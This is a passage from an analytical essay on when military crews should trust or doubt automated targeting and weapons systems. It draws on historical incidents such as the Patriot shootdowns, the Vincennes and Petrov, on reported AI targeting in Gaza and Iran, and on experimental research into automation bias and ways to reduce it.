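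Defenders of weapons like the Phalanx can reply that requiring approval for each shot would be worse. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres to a ship in under seven seconds. If the crew need ten seconds to confirm that it is hostile, it hits before they can approve a shot. An enemy can also fire several missiles together, which creates the same queue as the twelve trucks but leaves far less time to deal with it. The 2023 American directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from its special senior review when they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and engage only materiel targets, such as missiles.

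This reply is convincing about approval, but it doesn't show that the crew can veto individual shots. The crew can realistically control the automatic mode. They can decide when to turn it on and which directions it covers, and switch it off if a friendly helicopter is due in ten minutes. People have time to make these decisions, and this control is worth having even if nobody could stop a particular burst of fire.

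The case for a veto is much weaker for the munition hunting rocket launchers. The munition can circle while someone looks at the picture, and the usual consequence of waiting is that a launcher drives away. Requiring human approval is the better default there, at least until a launcher is about to fire on a city, when waiting could lead to as many deaths as it would on the ship.

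## Cases of trusting or doubting a machine

The Patriot, an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles, can run under either an approval rule or a veto. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the software prompts the crew for a response in semi-automatic mode and engages without their input in automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on the Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in a paper for the American think tank CNAS (2017) that it was one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

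In automatic mode, the Patriot is an autonomous weapon that people supervise. The machines in the other cases were not working as autonomous weapons. The Aegis combat system on the warship Vincennes, and the targeting software that Israel used in Gaza and the United States used against Iran, supported people who decided whether to attack. The Soviet satellites that Stanislav Petrov monitored only gave early warning.

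### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified an approaching object as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base. The Patriot crew queried it through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a coded signal, and got no answer. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with other units. They had about a minute to decide, and if the computer was right, the missile was heading for them. They fired, killing both men in the jet.

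The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado fitted them as it descended towards its airfield. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without its crew noticing. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. The board also thought that if they had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

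On 2 April, Patriot computers misidentified a US Navy jet flown by Lieutenant Nathan White as a ballistic missile. The crews were expecting Iraqi missiles and had little time. According to the MIT slides, crews have 10 to 60 seconds to identify a target and another 20 to select a launcher and load data into the missile. The Patriots fired and killed White.

Accounts differ on whether anyone ordered the shot. The AI Incident Database, which archives The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), describes the shot as following approval to fire. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer only ordered the launchers to be ready, and that the system fired by itself because it was in automatic mode. If Scharre is right, the crew authorised the attack without realising it.

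The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar. The board still judged Patriot a "substantial success" and credited it with destroying eight or nine Iraqi missiles. In a passage quoted by MIT Technology Review, it explained the errors by saying that the batteries operated largely automatically and "the operators were trained to trust the system's software". The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and many allied aircraft were in the air.

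The panel also blamed IFF, and found that radars were bad at sharing information with one another. According to Fox News, the panel called the poor IFF performance "not exactly a surprise", since many training exercises had revealed it, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. SpaceNews reports that the panel concluded the batteries had too much autonomy and operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets.

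A separate study by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory focused on Patriot's crews. It found that 18 percent of the system's engagements were attacks on friendly forces, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles out of 11 engagements. Hawley, who worked on the Army's follow-up studies, blamed the crews' uncritical trust in the automation, as well as training that taught them drills but not how the software goes wrong.

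### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf when its Aegis combat system tracked an aircraft that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport with both civilian and military traffic. The aircraft was Iran Air flight 655. The recorded data correctly show it climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification (IFF) code, but several crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending towards the ship and picking up speed.

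The crew had other reasons to be afraid. They were exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and had intelligence that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the Stark. One operator reported a military IFF code, which probably came from a different aircraft at the airport, because the operator had left the equipment pointed at the spot where the track began. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but the crew failed to find the flight, which had left late, on their timetable.

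Rogers had a little under four minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the false reports to stress and to what it called scenario fulfilment, in which the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Puscas, in the UNIDIR report on interfaces, puts more of the blame on the display, with some justification. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it off a smaller one and compare successive numbers in their heads to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Still, the numbers were available, and the captain of the Sides, a nearby frigate, was watching the same aircraft and concluded that it was not a threat.

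### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more, all at its highest level of confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker near Moscow that received the satellites' data, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real.

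Relations between the two countries were dreadful. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board. But Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not think it was ready. The staff who watched its images could not see the bright exhaust of a launch.

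A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would need much of that time to decide on a response, so Petrov had only minutes to judge the warning. He reported it as a false alarm. Ground radars, which could have detected missiles only later in their flight, then found nothing. Investigators eventually traced the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle that made it look like missile exhaust to the satellite's sensors.

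Petrov said later that he had been only about half sure. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years afterwards, when he knew he had been right, so his account may be neater than his thinking was that night. It is also unclear what would have happened if he had confirmed the warning. He could not launch anything himself, and someone above him might have had the same doubts.

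### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a program, Lavender, that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army also used Habsora, the decision-support system that proposes buildings as targets, and a tool that alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home.

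According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. The people it misidentified included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The officers said the army then bombed many of these men at home, and that early in the war it accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

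The Israeli military disputes the account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people to attack. It also says that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful and meets further restrictions in the military's directives.

The military and the officers may disagree less about the reviews than it seems, because the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did. An officer could be required to verify independently and still spend only 20 seconds doing it. The accounts of what Lavender does are harder to reconcile.

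*The New York Times* interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its limits on civilian harm after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The report supports part of Abraham's account but doesn't establish how long a typical review took, and no public inquiry with access to the military's records appears to have settled this.

The error rate is also uncertain. Responsible Statecraft refers to a "10% false positive rate", but the officers' figure is the share of *marked people* who were not militants, according to the army's own check. It is not the chance that Lavender would mark a given civilian.

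### AI-assisted targeting in Iran, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, later put the total at more than 5,500. He confirmed that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

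The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also provided decision support, but its exact role is less clear. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In the March *New York Times* report *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues write that Claude does not create targets directly but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

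Most of the argument about AI in the campaign concerns one strike on the first morning, when at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, though other counts differ.

According to Barnes and colleagues, the military's preliminary inquiry found that officers had set the coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that labelled the school as a military target. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016. By the time of the strike, the school had its own public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

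Some people in the American military apparently had reason to question the label. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) cites public reporting that an analyst raised concerns in 2019 but that the school stayed on the list. According to The Decoder, which relays a *Los Angeles Times* report, investigators found that the analyst's note went unseen because systems did not share data. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, describes a more deliberate failure. Sources told CNN that databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

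Reviewers should have had more time than the Patriot crews did. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the base was probably a deliberate target, which planners choose well in advance and reviewers normally check again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the campaign was so fast and large that older targets may not have been vetted again.

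Officials told the *Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources also blame human analysts. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school online. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that Maven would have done either. Good software can also leave an old label uncorrected if nobody uses it to check.

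A similar error happened in 1999 without any AI. The CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the American airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site.

There is good evidence that AI helped to choose and rank targets in the campaign, but no public evidence that it chose the school. It may have contributed indirectly by helping commanders produce and approve targets faster than analysts could recheck them. This suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and it may be hard to test. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, reports that the US military says it cannot tell whether particular strikes relied on machine learning. The report concerns a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student. At the time, a senior official had said that the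 strikes used AI.

Legal responsibility is a separate matter. In September, experts on a UN fact-finding mission said they had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, they concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, not collateral damage from a strike on the base. Like the preliminary inquiry, this conclusion is consistent with a targeting error, and it does not show that anyone knew the building was a school. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the US government rejects it. The Pentagon's own investigator reportedly submitted findings in April, but in October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon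 planned to withhold its report until after the November elections.

### The same advice in each case

Suppose everyone involved had followed a simple instruction, either to trust the system or to trust their own judgement.

| Case | Was the machine right? | "Trust the system" | "Trust your judgement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No | The crew did, and two airmen died | Could have saved them, if the crew had doubted the classification |
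| Iraqi missiles, 2003 | Yes | Patriots stopped eight or nine | Could have let some through |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, about the climb and the civilian code | Could have saved 290 people | The crew did, and 290 people died |
| Petrov, 1983 | No | Soviet leaders would have heard that an attack was under way | Petrov did, and was right |
| Gaza, from 2023 | Reportedly wrong about one marked person in ten | Attacks on people who were not militants | Little help to an officer with 20 seconds and no other information |
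| Minab, 2026 | The target label was wrong; the reported warnings of old data were right | Depends on which output the commanders trusted | Reportedly, commanders judged that they could ignore the warnings |

Neither trusting nor doubting the machine works in all four cases. The Patriot cases are perhaps the hardest to fit to a simple rule, because crews who trusted the same software shot down real missiles and killed allied airmen within a few weeks.

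The Minab row also shows that "the system" may produce two outputs that disagree. Similarly, on the Vincennes, the altitude data and the civilian code were correct, but the military code misled the crew because an operator had set up the equipment badly. An order to trust Aegis would not have told the crew which reading to believe.

Petrov could check the warning against evidence that did not come from the same software. He had a view of how a nuclear war would start, colleagues looking at the images, and radars that would soon confirm or contradict the satellites. His view of nuclear war could have been wrong, and would have misled him if the United States had really launched five missiles. But it gave him a reason to doubt this particular warning, which is more useful than a general distrust of machines.

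The crews in Kuwait and on the Vincennes also looked for outside evidence, but much of that evidence was only a lack of reply. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, the airliner did not answer the radio, and both crews took the silence as a sign of hostility. An enemy would have stayed silent, but so would a friendly jet with a dead transponder or an airline pilot busy talking to air traffic control. Silence was much weaker evidence than it seemed, particularly in Kuwait, where the Army already knew from exercises that IFF often failed.

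### Why the cases give no error rates

People remember these cases because they ended, or nearly ended, in disaster. Inquiries rarely examine operators who accepted a correct warning, or who doubted one for ten minutes without harm. A list of famous disasters therefore makes machines seem to fail more often than they do, and gives little evidence of how often human doubt fails.

The 18 percent from the Patriot study is the share of things Patriots fired at that were friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft that the software misclassified. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 allied sorties during the war, so two shootdowns come to about one for every 20,000 flights. That is not the misclassification rate either, because many flights never came near a Patriot, and the software may have misclassified others that crews then declined to shoot.

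Petrov's case cannot show how reliably officers like him distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Estimating that would require many false alarms as well as data from real attacks, which does not exist. Nobody can say whether an officer with his instincts would have recognised a real attack.

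## How people rely on machine advice in experiments

In experiments, researchers know which of the machine's outputs were right, so they can measure error rates that combat cases cannot provide. They can also give two groups the same advice and vary one condition between them, such as how long people have to decide.

### Accepting too much and too little

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) gave the field two basic terms, "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting it when it would help. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argued that people's trust should match what the machine can do. It distinguished the overall level of trust from its "resolution", meaning how closely trust follows differences in the machine's ability. Suppose a program is right 90 percent of the time and an operator accepts 90 percent of its proposals. The level of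 trust is right, but if the operator chooses which proposals to reject at random, about 90 percent of the wrong ones still get through.

The classic experiments on automation bias used a simple flight simulator. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some students an aid that told them when an event needed a response. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always correct. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without one. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time. Psychologists call missing the event an error of omission and following the wrong instruction an error of commission.

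In a 2000 follow-up, the same researchers found that the two errors have different causes. People miss events because they stop watching the gauges once a machine is monitoring them. They follow wrong instructions partly because they don't take into account information they already have, and partly because they believe the machine's judgement is better than theirs.

People can also misremember evidence that contradicted a machine. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning that the other instruments did not support. The pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

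Shared blame may also play a part. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering". People who follow a machine feel less guilt if the result is terrible, because the machine and whoever authorised it share the responsibility. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In the 2000 follow-up, students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, which fits the idea that people check less when they feel less accountable.

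People often start relying too little on a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), students searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers with a detection aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable one.

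People who have not seen a machine fail often favor its advice over a person's. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. An operator may therefore trust a new system too much for weeks, and then too little after one afternoon of errors.

### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested people on a task similar to the one the Patriot crews faced. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers.

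People who knew the least about AI switched their answers after its advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

Switching is not always a mistake, though, because the advice may be correct, so the direction of a switch is a better measure of judgement. In the appendix results for participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, those who knew little about AI switched in the right direction only about half the time, compared with nearly 70 percent for those who knew a lot. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people choose which advice to follow, but that knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who have it may differ in other ways.

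Participants also switched more when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested, but mainly if they already had above-average trust in AI. The others' general opinion of AI outweighed what they had just learned about this system.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look would settle the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent.

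The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft compared with the public's 52 percent, which is barely better than chance. Wrong advice therefore probably contradicted the cadets' own judgments more often, giving them more chances to be misled, but they still resisted it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make under-reliance far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high. If 702 people each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be 1,560 such rounds, close to the published total of 1,592 for the public. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. Someone who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having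 rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

The result on wrong advice is more solid, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, and the public took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

### Whether to strike

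*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to a real decision to kill than a survey that asks people to identify aircraft, a task with no obvious moral weight. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments.

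The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on one study.

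These results count against the idea that soldiers defer to a computer because it is a computer. But comparing two advisers doesn't show whether people accept too much from both. Officers who approved 90 percent of an analyst's targets and 80 percent of the software's would seem averse to the software, even if a third of its targets were wrong. People who know researchers are watching may also take more care than an officer with a long list of names. Some officers described spending 20 seconds on each target in Gaza.

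Dobos and colleagues had 81 Australian officer cadets each watch 12 short videos of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decide whether to fire a remote weapon. The stranger carried a rifle or handgun in some videos and a camera or phone in others. Some videos had labels like those an object-recognition program would add, and some of the labels were wrong.

Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference. In one set of videos, cadets made far more mistakes when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but did not measurably reduce them. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them all. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making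 in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they can see.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, got almost the opposite result. Their 135 participants saw eight aerial images, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants decided whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, decided again and chose whether to launch a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

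Participants did not follow the robot blindly, but they gave up far too many correct answers. They were right 72.1 percent of the time at first. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. If their first answers were just as accurate in the cases where the robot disagreed, they abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and corrected about 72 percent of their wrong ones.

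A likely reason for the difference is that the Australian cadets could keep looking at the person on the screen, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a brief flash, and rated their confidence in it at about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident at the start than those who changed it. Holbrook's experiment may be the better guide to how an operator looking at a blurred video of a truck would behave.

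Surveys of more senior officers mostly record attitudes. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in imaginary AI systems on a five-point scale, then rescaled the answers from 0 to 1. Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderately precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise ones, and was higher when AI collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly one hundred responses and cautions that the sample does not represent the US military.

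In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none said they followed it blindly. But people who follow a machine blindly seldom describe themselves that way, and Holbrook's participants might have given equally sensible answers in a questionnaire.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

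A military also needs to know whether the person adds anything to what the machine could do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

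| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

Approving or rejecting a target is a choice between fixed options, and the average result for that kind of task was a loss. The last two rows matter more because they show that people improved the result when they were better at the task than the machine and worsened it when the machine was better.

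One set of experiments in the analysis used the same procedure on different tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 73 percent of the time and people 55 percent. People who had the AI's advice were right 69 percent of the time, less than the AI alone. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the machine is wrong.

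Holbrook's figures show how a person can benefit from a machine's advice and still be less accurate than the machine alone. If the robot had been right 90 percent of the time, its errors had been independent of the participants' errors, and the participants had responded to disagreement as before, their accuracy would have risen from 72 to about 86 percent, still below the robot's 90. With the other assumptions unchanged, any robot that was right more than about two-thirds of the time would have improved their accuracy.

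Newer AI has not changed the pattern much. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The older analysis may still be more relevant to weapons, since target-recognition software mostly classifies images.

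*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is one recent exception. People working with the language model GPT-4o outperformed the model alone, and they did better than they had on their own, even on questions the model could not solve by itself. The paper attributes this to a skill that includes drawing out useful answers and checking them for errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than today's models, so people had more to add.

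These averages undermine the common assumption that adding a person to a good machine must make it safer. They do not settle whether a weapon needs an operator, because they measure performance on the tasks researchers chose, and an operator may also be there to notice something nobody tested.

### Training people on the machine's errors

A remedy can make people accept wrong advice less often simply by making them refuse advice more often. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses two measures that help detect this: how often people switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. If a remedy raises one measure and lowers the other, people may just be accepting more or less advice overall. If one rises and the other does not fall, people have become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

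In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees see a diagnostic aid fail during practice on a simulated spacecraft life-support system. Those trainees later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but this did not completely protect them from following a wrong diagnosis. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which they overlook problems the machine has missed.

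Of these remedies, this kind of training may be the most likely to improve discernment, because people find out whether an output is right by checking it. But they need something to check it against. Even if Holbrook's participants had learned all about robot errors, they would still have had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's assessment.

### Displaying the machine's confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a system that helped pilots deal with ice on an aircraft. Instructor pilots who saw a continuously updated display of the system's confidence stalled less often in the simulator than those who didn't, and were more likely to reverse a decision when the system's advice had been poor. The display helped experienced people tell good advice from poor under time pressure.

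Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, told some participants how reliable a simulated friend-or-foe aid was overall. Those participants matched their readiness to shoot more closely to the aid's reliability. The figure helped them judge how much to trust the aid in general, but not which particular outputs to doubt.

In the 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Such a display can help only if the stated confidence falls when the machine is likely to be wrong and people notice.

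### Explaining the output

Explanations help people use machine advice less than their popularity suggests. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model's explanations changed how much people relied on its predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. People were especially good at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

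Explaining a machine's weaknesses to people can lead them to rely on it too much. When Dzindolet and colleagues told students why the detection aid might make mistakes, the students trusted it and relied on it more, including when this was unwarranted.

Some results are more encouraging. A National Intelligence University (2023) study for the US intelligence community reported that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI advice that was easier to explain, although they engaged reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. The 2026 meta-analysis found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself, while the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Both meta-analyses compare experiments that also differed in other ways.

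In the Israeli experiments, extra detail removed participants' preference for human sources. According to the abstract, the detail also promoted more thoughtful evaluation, but the loss of that preference does not show that participants approved more of the right strikes and fewer of the wrong ones. Overall, explanations seem to have a more reliable effect on how many outputs people accept than on which ones. They are most likely to help when they give the operator something to check, such as the source image and its date.

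### Forcing a delay

*From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medicine, summarises earlier experiments in which people relied more on AI if they had little time to look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion. When they had enough time after seeing it, they evaluated it better and followed it less blindly.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think about an AI's suggestions, including a delay before the suggestion appeared. As a group, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations. Participants least liked the designs that worked best, which is a practical problem for any military that lets operators change the settings.

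Accepting wrong advice less often does not by itself show that people are better at telling good advice from bad. A delay only gives them a chance to check. If the video is too blurred to interpret, another twenty seconds of looking may just make the operator more hesitant.

### Making the person judge first

An operator who records a judgement before seeing the machine's output cannot simply adopt that output. Fogliato and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them stick to it.

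This is the clearest example of a remedy that made people accept less of the machine's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Like a rule that requires approval for each attack, it suits a strike on a truck better than missile defence.

People can defer to a machine even after making their own judgment. Holbrook's participants all gave their own answer before hearing the robot's, but they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with.

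### How far volunteers can stand in for crews

Students and online volunteers seem to be reasonable guides to the kinds of mistakes crews make. Airline pilots made errors of omission and commission much as students did. Skitka and colleagues also found that working in pairs did not protect students from either error, so a second person at the console may not catch what the first one misses.

Experiments on volunteers are much less useful for estimating how often trained people err. In the aircraft experiment, members of the public started with accuracy little better than chance, so they had less to lose by following advice than an expert would. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people recruited through online task markets benefited less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

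Expertise can also lead people to rely too little on machine advice. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts used an algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A test on students could therefore overstate automation bias among experienced crews and miss any tendency to ignore good advice.

Cadets are a closer match, but they are still students who have not spent years operating a weapon. Michael Horowitz, a researcher on the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

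A larger difference is how often the machine fails. In the aircraft experiments, about half the advice was wrong, and Holbrook's robot answered at random. A weapon in service may be right hundreds of times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varied. Cadets who resist bad advice during a 12-minute survey may not resist it after six months of good advice. To find out, researchers would have to follow trained crews on their own equipment through a long run of correct outputs and then give them a wrong one.

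## Calculating when a second check is worth it

Even crews who resist bad advice cannot check everything a machine reports, so they have to choose which outputs to check. A simple calculation can help them choose if someone has measured how often the machine is wrong and is willing to say how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts objects into types, reports that a truck is a mobile rocket launcher. Let p be the probability, given everything the operator knows, that the truck is a lawful target. If the operator strikes, there is a probability of 1 − p that the strike is wrongful. If the operator holds fire, there is a probability of p that a launcher gets away. Call the cost of a wrongful strike W and the cost of a missed target M. Striking has the lower expected cost when

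(1 − p) × W < p × M

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a commander thinks a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. The crew of a ship under missile attack might think letting a missile through is four times as bad as shooting at something harmless, in which case the threshold is only 0.2.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a disease they have not confirmed. Malaria can kill quickly, so they may treat it even when it is not very likely, as *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains. But they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

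### What a single flag is worth

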